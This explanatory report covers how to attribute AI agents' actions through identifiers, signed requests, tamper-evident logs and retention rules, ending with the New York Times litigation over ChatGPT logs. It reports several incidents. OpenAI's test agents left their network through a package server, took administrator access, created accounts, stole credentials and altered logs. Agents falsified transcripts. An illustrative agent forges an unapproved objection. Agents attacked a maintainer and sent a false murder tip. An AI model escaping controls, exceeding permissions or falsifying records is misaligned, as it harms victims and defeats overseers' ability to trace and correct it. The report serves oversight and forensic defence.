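The Board had an advantage over the investigators at OpenAI because it did not have to rely on Microsoft's records alone. It questioned 20 organisations and experts, including victims, government agencies and other cloud companies. It recommended that cloud companies provide a minimum standard of audit logs by default, at no extra charge. If Microsoft had done so before the attack, Commerce could have checked the dates itself.

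## Giving AI agents identifiers and activity logs

Websites usually keep access logs, but the entry for an AI agent's visit may contain only a time, a network address and a browser name that any program can fake. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed that each running agent carry an identifier, as aircraft carry tail numbers.

The identifier refers to one instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. Two sessions with the same model would have different identifiers, even if the same person ran both. Among existing substitutes, a user account is coarser because it covers everything a person's agents do, and a login or API key works at only one service, so it can't link an agent's actions across sites.

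Part of the identifier specifies the system and its version, and the rest specifies the instance. Chan and colleagues would also link the identifier to the system's documentation and past incidents, and to any agents that the instance started or that started it. In their example, a user's agent starts several other agents, at different companies, to make scam phone calls. The phone company records each caller's identifier, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The police might have found both by tracing network addresses instead, and Chan and colleagues accept that the identifiers might only have saved time.

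### From issuing an identifier to finding the user

The company that runs the agent, usually its developer, issues the identifier when a session starts. The identifier stays the same if the user reopens the session, but if the user splits the session into two branches, each branch gets a new identifier linked to the old one. A user can avoid this link by pasting the old conversation into a new session.

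The company then has to bind the agent to a person or firm. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, divide this into verifying the identity of the person or firm and linking it to the agent. They compare the arrangement to a car's number plate, which anyone can read, but only the registry has the owner's name. The developer or a trusted intermediary could hold the name and disclose it only under legal process, as internet providers do with their subscribers' details.

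Binding establishes whose agent it is, but not what that person allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for websites to check both, by extending the technology that lets people sign in to one site with an account from another, such as Google. The user logs in to an identity provider, registers the agent there, and signs a delegation token. This digital document refers to separate tokens describing the user and the agent, and states what the agent may do and until when. It can also include an address where websites can record what the agent did.

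Permissions in ordinary language are often vague, so South and colleagues propose having a model translate them into exact rules for the user to check. For example, a user might allow an agent into the folders about "projectAlpha" but not the financial ones, and the model would list the permitted folders. The approved list would be much better evidence for an investigator than the original sentence, because it identifies exactly which folders the agent was allowed to use.

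Next, the company signs the agent's requests so that impostors cannot use its identifiers. It signs with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. Only someone with the private key can make a valid signature. The signature has to cover the request as well as the identifier, because otherwise an attacker could copy a genuine identifier and its signature onto a different request.

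The website stores the identifier and signature with its record of the request. If the request proves harmful, the site can send the identifier to the company, which can use it to find the session without searching its transcripts for matching credentials and account names. A court can then order the company to disclose the user's name.

### What the log needs

Once the company has found the session, how much an investigator can learn depends on the session's activity log. The table combines the records that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep with the records of permission and approval that the other proposals would create.

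| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Time of each entry | The order of events, and which entries match the victim's log |
| Model, version and instance, with links to parent and child agents | Which system acted, and which other sessions to read |
| Account and session, under a pseudonym | Whose session it was, once a court orders disclosure |
| System prompt, user messages and outside text the agent read | Where an instruction came from |
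| Reasoning trace | How the agent accounted for its choices |
| Tool calls, with full results and errors | What the agent did, and whether it worked around a block |
| Credential behind each tool call, and how the agent got it | Whether the login belonged to the user, the developer or a stranger |
| Permissions in force at the time | What the user had allowed in general |
| Approvals, with the exact text on the screen, the person and the time | Which actions the user specifically agreed to |

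Records of approvals need the exact text because a click on "continue" is poor evidence that somebody agreed to a payment. They also need the times because people who get too many requests may grant them without reading them, which South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue". If a user granted 200 requests, each within a second, they probably read none of them.

Logging everything in this detail would be expensive and intrusive. Chan and colleagues suggest matching the detail to the risk, so that an agent trading shares would leave a fuller log than one looking up recipes. They also want the websites and other services agents use to keep logs, which would be a useful check on the developer's logs.

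### Following a request back to a user

Suppose a council's planning website receives an objection to a building project in the name of a neighbour, who says she never sent it. The site's log contains:

- **Time:** 3 March, 14:02:07 UTC
- **Operator's key address:** agents.example.com
- **Agent and version:** assistant/4.1
- **Instance:** 7f3a
- **User:** anonymous
- **Delegation token:** d-19
- **Hash of the submitted text**, covered by the operator's signature

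This is an invented case, but *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes similar labels for web requests, including one for the user that can read "anonymous". The investigation might go as follows:

1. The council fetches the public key from agents.example.com and finds that the signature is valid. The request therefore came from someone with that company's private key.
2. The council sends the company the time, instance and hash, and asks it to preserve the session. The company finds 7f3a and confirms that its agent submitted that text.
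3. The police obtain a court order. The company discloses the account, and the identity provider confirms that d-19 belongs to Maria, who lives opposite the site.
4. The police check that nobody had taken over Maria's account. The device and network address match her earlier logins.
5. They read the activity log. At 13:55, Maria asked the agent to object to the project. At 13:58, she approved the text of one objection in her own name. The agent then read on the council's website that objections from several households carry more weight, and at 14:02 it sent another in the neighbour's name. The log contains no approval for that one.

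Maria directed the first objection, but the agent forged the other autonomously. Without the record of approvals, the police would have known only that Maria's agent sent both, and might well have blamed her for the forgery. If she had told the agent to "send one from next door too", the first four steps would have gone the same way.

### What exists in December 2026

The council could already take the first step with some agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on a protocol called Web Bot Auth. Under the September draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), operators publish their keys at a web address and sign their agents' requests. The address serves as the identifier.

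The draft does not authenticate users or cover delegation, and it discourages keys tied to individuals because websites could use them for tracking. A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the request, but not who operates the agent. In the example, the council would have reached the company but would have had no instance number to give it.

The signature also does not have to cover what the agent wrote. At a minimum, it covers the website's name, the address of the keys, and technical details such as the expiry time. Anyone who obtains a request signed this way could reuse the signature on the same site, with different text, until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. The internet company Cloudflare, which checks these signatures for websites, recommends about a minute, according to its blog post *web-bot-auth*.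 Operators can add a hash of the text, but the draft does not require it. In a forged objection or a false tip to the police, the text is the harmful part, so an investigator should find out whether the signature covers it.

The same blog post gives 30 April 2026 as the working group's target for submitting its main specifications for approval. In September, the group's draft was still in its first version. In a survey of the field, *AI Identity* (2026) describes another IETF proposal, which would give each agent a certificate with a name inside its organisation's own domain. That is closer to an identifier for each agent, but it is an individual submission, not an agreed standard.

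The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February it published a concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST (2026) asked for comments on how to identify and audit agents and on non-repudiation (making it hard for someone to deny an action later). The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a 10 November conference talk on NIST's next steps, Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST does not appear to have issued a standard since the talk.

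Few agents identify themselves reliably. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published stable names and network addresses that websites could check. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

Meta's personal agent, Muse, began signing some requests around 12 October, but few carried a signature by the end of the month (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*). Signing by Muse could make a large difference because Muse sends most of the agent requests that one security company sees (Southern, 2026, *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*).

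Websites would also have to check the signatures. The security company DataDome tested 21,491 websites with ten automated visitors, and 65.3 percent of the sites let all ten through (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). This suggests that most sites do little to find out who is visiting, though the test did not measure signature checks.

### Stolen and shared credentials

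If an agent signs its requests but logs in with a stranger's password, the website's log would contain two conflicting names, one from the login and one from the signature. An investigator would then have good reason to suspect that the password was stolen instead of blaming the login's owner. But an agent that goes through someone else's computer, as OpenAI's agents did in July, may leave no identifier on the victim's systems.

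An attacker could also steal the signing key, and the IETF draft has no way to revoke it. The operator can remove the key from its published list, but websites may keep accepting it until their stored copies of the list expire. Chan and colleagues worry that people who trust identifiers too much will accuse innocent users who cannot afford to prove the system wrong, and they advise against using an identifier as the only evidence. A valid signature does not prove that an AI system acted, because an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out.

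Shared logins are easier to fix. OpenAI had designed its test environment's network controls partly to prevent "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions". Giving each test run its own package-server credential would have served that purpose better than sharing one across runs.

Once the agents gained administrator access, they created a new user account on the server, so separate credentials would no longer have been reliable. An agent that can create accounts can give itself a new identity. The operator therefore needs to issue identifiers and sign requests on a system that its agents cannot control.

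### Operators who leave the identifier out

Whether a company can enforce the use of an identifier depends on where the agent's requests come from. ChatGPT Agent uses a browser that OpenAI runs, so OpenAI can sign every request. Claude Code runs commands on the customer's machine, so the resulting web requests come from there. Anthropic could add an identifier to the software, but an attacker could remove it.

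Most requests to websites are unsigned, so, as Meunier and Major state, a missing signature is not evidence that the sender is an AI system or is hiding anything. Chan and colleagues would focus identifier requirements on services where agents can do the most damage. For example, a bank could require an identifier for large transfers, and a phone company could require one for calls. Agents could still avoid these requirements by posing as people.

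A website could also try to recognise agents that do not identify themselves. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a method that combines several layers of fingerprinting. *AI Identity* argues that behaviour cannot serve as an identity, because an agent can act differently each time it receives the same prompt. Fingerprinting may still show which product an agent resembles, but it is much less likely to distinguish one customer's agent from another's.

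When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, there may be no company to issue an identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest issuing identifiers through an automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates. This would let honest users access services that require identifiers, but it would do little to identify attackers, who could request a new identifier for each attack unless the issuer checked who they were.

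### Tracking ordinary users

An identifier that helps police follow an agent from site to site also helps advertisers do the same. Websites could pool their records of the identifier, as they do with cookies, and learn a great deal about the agent's user. In South and colleagues' design, the identity provider could see which services each agent uses. A leak of the database that links identifiers to accounts would expose everyone in it, and a government could demand the same data to find its critics.

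South and colleagues mention giving each website a different pseudonym for the same user. This would make tracking harder, but two victims comparing their logs could no longer tell that the same agent had attacked both, and would have to ask the provider. That seems acceptable, since a court could decide when the provider should answer. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now, and would still let agents without identifiers use services.

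### Which incidents identifiers would help with

Identifiers would be most useful when an agent belonging to a cooperative company or user causes harm. If Anthropic had signed the false tip in Philadelphia, the police could have traced it to the company once someone found it in the spam folder, without waiting for Anthropic to search its logs. Identifiers in the UK institute's tests could have shown GitHub's reviewers that the agent continuing the rejected work came from the same evaluation.

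Whether an identifier would have helped trace the agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer would have depended on the agent's operator. The operator ran the agent themselves and stayed anonymous, so they might well have switched the identifier off. GitHub could have required an identifier before letting the agent post, but the operator could have tried to pass the agent off as a person.

Identifiers on web requests would have done little to help attribute the Mexican break-ins or the GTG-1002 campaign. The attackers controlled the software that contacted their victims and had every reason to remove any identifier. But they had to send requests to Anthropic to get Claude's answers. The developer's usage records are therefore more valuable in such cases than anything an agent might show a website.

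The Hugging Face intrusion would have been a difficult case for agent identifiers even though OpenAI was willing to be identified. OpenAI could have signed its agents' traffic at the approved exit from its network, but the agents left through a package server meant to keep them off the internet.

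## Making logs hard to alter and safe to hold

An activity log is good evidence only if nobody has changed it. An intruder on a company's servers might delete the entries that record the break-in, and the company might remove embarrassing entries before an investigator arrives. The AI system may also tamper with the record. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

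Access controls can keep out intruders and agents, but not the company that runs the log. The company could give an outsider a full copy as the log grows, but that would expose its customers' conversations. A tamper-evident log avoids this exposure because the outsider needs only a few bytes to detect a later change.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

These logs depend on hashes. Changing one character of a text changes its hash completely, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash.

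In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If somebody edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in entry 501. To hide the edit, they have to change entry 501, then entry 502, and so on to the end of the log. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of agents' runs, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on digital timestamps.

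Hash chains are slow to check. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that proving one event belongs to a chain of 80 million might take 800 MB of data. Their own design needed 3 KB because it used a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. For an archive of four transcripts, the company computes:

- **Four hashes, one per transcript:** h1, h2, h3 and h4
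- **Two hashes of pairs:** h12, from h1 and h2 together, and h34, from h3 and h4 together
- **The root:** the hash of h12 and h34 together

Suppose an auditor already has the root and wants to check transcript 3. The company supplies the transcript, h4 and h12. The auditor hashes the transcript to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines that with h12. If the result equals the root, the auditor knows that transcript 3 was in the archive and has not changed, without having read the other three transcripts.

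The proof that a transcript belongs to the archive grows by one hash each time the archive doubles in size. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in 2026. That number lies between 2²⁸ (about 268 million) and 2²⁹ (about 537 million), so the proof for an archive of that size takes 29 hashes, or 928 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

A company can also use the tree to prove that it has only added to its log. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9162*, a technical standard for public logs of website certificates, gives an example of a log that grows from four entries to seven. The company supplies one hash covering the three new entries, and the auditor combines it with the old root. The result should equal the new root, but would not if the company had altered any of the first four entries.

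### Why an outsider must hold the root

A company that holds both the log and the only copy of the root can edit a transcript, recompute every hash above it and present the new root as the original. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, acknowledges that its hash chain reveals a complete rewrite only if someone has stored the latest hash elsewhere.

A company could also show the regulator one version of a log and the victim another. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested ways to detect both edits and second versions, using a log of 10,000 simulated agent events. A hash chain caught edits in nine of ten positions, missing only the last entry, which had no later entry to check it against. Adding a Merkle tree fixed that. Neither method detected a second version of the log until the researchers stored the roots externally, which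 exposed it in all ten tests.

The outsider could be a public log or a timestamping service, which signs the root together with the time. Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer a public blockchain because the parties to a dispute don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. That could matter when the victim and the developer are in rival countries. In most cases, sending the root to two or three timestamping services would probably work as well.

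The root protects log entries only after the company has lodged it. If the company lodges a root each midnight, it can rewrite the day's entries until then. Somebody also has to check the entries, because Crosby and Wallach point out that a company can tamper freely with any entry it knows nobody will audit.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that an entry has not changed since the company lodged the root, but not that the entry was true or that the log is complete.

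Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log and then made the software around the model write false records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it recorded a sentence the model had never produced, but the hash chain verified in all 28.

Logs can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, another widely used coding agent, rejects a reply from the model if it contains several tool calls, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that it had dropped replies in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. An investigator checking whether the model had attempted a particular command could read one of these logs, see no sign that anything was missing, and wrongly conclude that it had not.

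Careful reading does not reliably find such problems. When Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, a panel of human readers noticed 37 percent of the changes and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the originals. One AI model noticed 85 percent of the changes but wrongly flagged 42 percent of the originals.

Even an obvious gap in a log can have several explanations. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, someone may have deleted the entry, or a person may have sent it from the account. Zhao would leave the question open until another record showed who sent it.

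A developer's own log can therefore be strong evidence that its agent attacked somebody, but only weak evidence that it did not. To clear its agent, the developer needs a record from somewhere the agent could not have avoided.

### Adding a second record

The simplest improvement is to record an agent's actions on a system the agent cannot reach. OpenAI's agents altered some action logs during the July tests, but investigators read transcripts from a different source. METR did not see the agents successfully edit that source between 7 and 13 July.

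Dai and colleagues built a second record of this kind. Separate software logged everything that passed between the agent's software and the model, every process the agent started and every file it changed. The researchers compared the two records, looking for entries that appeared in only one. In a test on 84 runs with rules fixed beforehand, they found 64 of 66 alterations. On the 84 unaltered records, the check for invented entries raised no false alarms, and the check for missing entries flagged 15, all because SWE-agent really had dropped replies.

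Logging processes as well as messages helped. In another test, the agent's software changed a failed result to a pass before it reached either the model or the log, so the false result appeared in both records of the conversation. The process log still showed the failure, and revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred.

If one company keeps both records, it can falsify both. Dai and colleagues therefore also obtained the model provider's stored copies of 708 requests and replies, which matched their own exactly. A customer who wanted to hide what an agent had done would have to get the provider to change its copy too, so investigators have good reason to ask for the provider's records even when the customer has handed over a complete log. In a developer's internal tests, the developer is also the model provider, so the second record has to come from a cloud operator or a service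 the agent contacted.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that such services issue receipts. The service signs a record of what the agent did, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and adds it to a public log. A receipt could help settle a dispute about a payment or a form. It would be much less useful after a break-in, because an agent that bypasses a service's normal interface may not trigger one.

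Trusted hardware could make it harder to bypass the logging software. Some processors can sign a statement of which program they are running, and an outsider can check that statement against the published version of the program. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the software that carries out an agent's tool calls on such a processor, but they have not built this. The outsider would still have to trust the hardware, and Crosby and Wallach warn that an attacker may have complete physical access to it, as a developer with its own data centre does.

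Two proposals address doubts about which model produced an answer, for example when a reseller may have switched models. With *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model and returns a commitment with each answer. The commitment fixes the numbers from which the model chose its words, and an auditor can pick answers at random and demand proof that these numbers came from the published model. *AEX* (2026) would attach a signed statement that links each answer to its request and records any changes an intermediary made. AEX is simpler, but it relies on the signer's honesty.

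### Limiting what each party can read

A complete log is valuable to thieves as well as investigators, so the company should encrypt it. If the company alone holds the key, one dishonest employee or one break-in could expose everything. Secret sharing splits the key among several holders. To let any two of three holders open the log, the company draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point is compatible with every possible key.

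The holders might be the developer, an outside auditor and a custodian chosen by a court. Neither the developer nor the auditor could then browse old transcripts alone. However, the developer still has the text while its model is answering, so this arrangement relies on the developer to delete its unencrypted copy.

Any two holders who rebuild the key could read everything it protects. Bindschaedler and colleagues reduce this risk by deriving a separate key for every event from a master secret. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets three keys and cannot work out the others. Their system keeps the master secret in one place, so it would make sense to split it among several holders.

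#### Committing now and disclosing later

A developer can deposit the root hash of its logs soon after an incident, when it may not yet know which transcripts matter. Months later, it can disclose single transcripts, each with a short proof that it was in those logs. The developer should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who suspects that an entry contains only a particular customer's name could hash that name and see whether the result matches.

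Anthropic already does something similar with software vulnerabilities found by its models. It publishes a hash of each finding and adds details as disclosure proceeds, so it can later prove what it had found without helping attackers in the meantime. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or listed the hash, so an outsider should rely only on the date the hash became public.

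A company that commits to a log can still delete private content later. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers hashes of the content, so the company can prove that the remaining entries are unchanged even after erasing the content. But an investigator who arrives after the deletion cannot recover what the agent wrote.

#### Matching evidence between two companies

When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence on 20 July, sharing the stolen credentials was fairly safe because Hugging Face's own service had issued them. But the companies also compared the name of an OpenAI server and an account at a third company. If the two investigations had been unrelated, each company might have revealed something confidential for no benefit.

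Private set intersection would have let them make the comparison without that risk. In one common version:

1. Each company lists its credentials, server names and account names in an agreed format, and hashes each entry to a number.
2. Each company chooses a secret number and raises its hashes to that power, keeping only the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime. It sends the results to the other company.
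3. Each company raises the numbers it receives to the power of its own secret. It returns them in the same order.
4. Any entry on both lists now has the same final number, because (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ. The companies can see which of their entries match, but cannot read the others.

Suppose a stolen credential hashes to 5, the prime is 23, and the secrets are 3 for OpenAI and 7 for Hugging Face. OpenAI computes 5³, divides it by 23, and sends the remainder, 10. Hugging Face does the same with 5⁷ and sends 17. Hugging Face then computes 10⁷ and OpenAI computes 17³, and both get a remainder of 14 after dividing by 23. Real systems use numbers so large that neither company can work out the other's secret.

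With the evidence both companies had by 20 July, the method would have produced at least four matches: two credentials, the server and the account. That would have given them good reason to talk openly. Exchanging ordinary hashes would not have protected the server name, because someone could have guessed the name and checked whether its hash matched.

The method might also have worked earlier. On 17 July, OpenAI did not know that its agents had stolen anything, but it could have submitted every credential in their logs, because Hugging Face would have learned only about the ones it already had. The main danger is that a company could fill its list with guesses to find out what the other side knows, so the two should agree on a maximum list length. A match also does not reveal how either company got the credential.

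#### Summaries without identities

Sometimes an investigator needs to know what happened but not whose data was involved. The label "Organization 1" in OpenAI's technical report lets readers follow how the agents used one company's service without learning its name. A consistent label is better than a blank because a reader could not tell whether two blanks referred to the same account.

Removing names often doesn't hide a person's identity. A summary about an unnamed virologist who applied for a grant at a particular laboratory might identify that person to any colleague. Removing more detail protects the person better but makes the summary harder to check. For example, where METR had to paraphrase the agents' reasoning, readers have to trust its wording. A developer could reduce this problem by lodging the root of the original transcripts when it publishes a summary. A court could later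 compare the summary with the transcripts, using the root to confirm that nobody had changed them since.

### Costs and deployment

Researchers have measured the cost of several of these methods.

| System | What it adds | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Hash chain, Merkle tree and roots on a public blockchain | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log; about $2.30 per 100,000 events for the blockchain |
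| *Hearsay* | Second record of model traffic and processes | Storage of 2.78 times the size of the agents' own records, or 1.08 times without repeated copies |
| *IMMACULATE* | Commitments that tie answers to a model | About 1 KB of stored data per token |

For ordinary logs, the processing, storage and fees required are hardly a reason not to use a hash chain or a Merkle tree. At the *Agent Flight Recorder* rates, the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered would have taken less than a second of extra processing, 9 MB of storage and about 40 cents in blockchain fees. The fee figure is a projection from a test network, and the fees would have been about $1,200 on the main Ethereum blockchain. *IMMACULATE* is far more demanding and would need about 50 MB for a run in which the model wrote 50,000 tokens.

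The best-established system is Certificate Transparency, described in *RFC 9162*. It keeps public logs of the certificates that let browsers confirm they have reached the right website, and according to *Right to History* (2026) it now protects billions of certificates. Companies that issue certificates have a strong reason to take part, because browsers can reject a certificate that is not in a log. AI developers lack this incentive, because nobody yet refuses to deal with an AI agent whose developer has not lodged a root.

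AWS CloudTrail, an Amazon logging service for cloud customers, supplies hashes for checking whether log files have changed. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that its users have to trust Amazon, which would be a problem if Amazon were a party to a dispute.

Agent software mostly lacks this protection. None of the 16 frameworks for building and running agents that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log that the software could only add to, and one of those also had a checksum. An IETF draft from September 2026 would require tamper-evident records for agents, but Zhao notes that its minimum fields omit details such as an email's recipient. No large AI developer appears to have announced that it deposits roots of its transcripts with an outside party.

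## Deciding how long to keep usage records

A hash can prove that a transcript is unaltered, but it cannot recover a deleted one. Some incidents come to light only months later, so investigators would like developers to keep everything. Customers have good reasons to want their conversations deleted, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, their unpublished work and each other, and anything a company stores can be stolen, misused by a dishonest employee or obtained by a court. A company that keeps conversations for a year instead of 30 days could lose about twelve times as many in a single break-in.

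### How late the questions come

The incidents of 2026 give a rough idea of how long records need to last. The delay in the table is the time from the agent's last action to the day somebody worked out whose agent it was.

| Incident | Delay | 30-day retention | 90-day retention | One-year retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, July | 7 days | Record survives | Record survives | Record survives |
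| False murder tip in Philadelphia, July | 72 days | Too late | Record survives | Record survives |
| Earlier probing of Hugging Face, May | About four months, until an outside researcher recognised it | Too late | Too late | Record survives |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion, January | About seven months | Too late | Too late | Record survives |

All these agents belonged to developers running their own tests, so the retention periods for customers' conversations did not apply to the records. The last three columns show what would have happened if a customer's agent had done the same things and the developer had deleted the transcript on schedule.

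Even a 90-day rule would have left the police in the Philadelphia case only nine days to ask Anthropic to keep the transcript, because they heard about the tip on day 81. In a long campaign, the earliest records can also expire before an investigator arrives. The break-ins at Mexican government agencies lasted about seven weeks, so under a 30-day rule, an investigator who arrived on the last day would have found the first three weeks missing.

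Four incidents are too few to show how long the delay usually is. They probably also make it look too short, because an incident may never appear in a table like this one if the developer deleted the transcript before anyone asked about it.

The longest delays all involved internal tests, so an easy first step would be to keep the transcripts of those tests for at least a year. Staff and automated systems wrote the prompts, so keeping the transcripts would expose few customers, although a transcript may contain data that an agent took from a third party.

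### What developers keep now

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest American developers of AI agents, have similar basic terms for keeping usage records. The terms are in OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *Covered Models*. An API is the connection through which a customer's own software uses a model.

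| Service | Normal period for prompts and outputs | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Longer for legal or security reasons |
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days | Nothing stored for customers with zero data retention |
| Claude, personal accounts | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years, without identifying details, if the user allows training; up to 2 years if safety systems flag the chat |
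| Claude's API, most models | Up to 30 days | Nothing stored under a zero data retention agreement; up to 2 years if flagged |
| Claude's API, Mythos and Fable models since version 5 | At least 30 days | Zero data retention only for some customers, as a temporary arrangement |

On a personal account, the 30 days begin when the user deletes the chat. A user who never deletes chats may leave a record that lasts for years, but an attacker can delete a chat on the day it takes place.

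Keeping flagged conversations longer helps to some extent. Anthropic keeps them for up to two years, and the scores its safety systems gave them for up to seven. But the cases that surface late tend to be those that nobody noticed at the time, so they are less likely to have been flagged. For example, a filter built to catch cyberattacks would probably not have flagged a vague tip about a murder.

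Anthropic introduced the 30-day minimum retention period for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. The rule also applies when a customer reaches the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. If a reviewer opens a flagged one, the access is recorded in a log that the reviewer cannot change.

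Anthropic expected customers to dislike its data logging requirement and said it could harm the business if competitors did not follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero data retention. It also described Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests. The text stays on machines the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines under encryption keys that only the customer has. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a suspected problem but cannot read the conversation. The one exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for review because US law requires it to report them.

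Anthropic then moved some way towards the same position. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets a business keep the logs in its own cloud account under its own keys. Anthropic's software scans the logs and sends warnings to the customer's security team. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

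Both systems may well detect misuse without exposing much to the developer, but they are less useful for attribution because they leave the evidence with the customer. That works well if a thief has used the customer's API key, since the customer will want to find the thief. But if the customer's own employee or agent carried out the attack, the customer can delete the transcript, and the developer may have only a note that the account triggered a cyber warning on a certain day.

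### The New York Times case

The largest dispute so far over stored AI conversations is about copyright, not security. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and in April 2025 a dozen similar cases were combined in a Manhattan court. The news organisations wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their work.

The news organizations suing OpenAI complained that it had been deleting a significant share of its ChatGPT output logs since the day The New York Times sued. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, according to a later order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025). The order applied to ordinary ChatGPT users, including chats they had chosen to delete, and to most API customers. It did not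 affect customers with zero data retention, since OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

OpenAI argued that the order broke its privacy promises to people who had no part in the lawsuit. The two sides eventually agreed to end the order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to save new data on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving the logs of accounts linked to websites that the news organisations had named.

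By then the argument had moved on to how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, The Times first asked for 1.4 billion. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) describes a later request for 120 million and OpenAI's counteroffer of 20 million, which the news organisations accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI instead proposed to search those 20 million and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

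Judge Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. Conversations that contained none of the plaintiffs' articles were still relevant because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with news sites. Judge Stein called users' privacy interests "sincere" but thought the size of the sample, the removal of personal details, and a court order restricting who could use the material protected them well enough. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones had been tapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

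OpenAI complied. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows these cases, reports that in March Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, again without personal details. These conversations date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

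That was apparently the latest ruling on access to the conversations. In July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable by compressing them, kept deleting after the May 2025 order, and removed so much from the 20 million conversations that they became "unusable". They also say OpenAI had already searched its logs for their work while telling the court it could not. OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions about the motion, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on it. In November, Judge Stein was about to consider, without a trial, whether training on copyrighted work is lawful, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

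The case shows that a court can obtain stored conversations for a purpose that neither the company nor its users had in mind. If a government required developers to keep conversations to trace cyberattacks, lawyers in divorces and employment disputes would soon ask for them too. A retention law would have to limit who may use the records as well as how long developers keep them.

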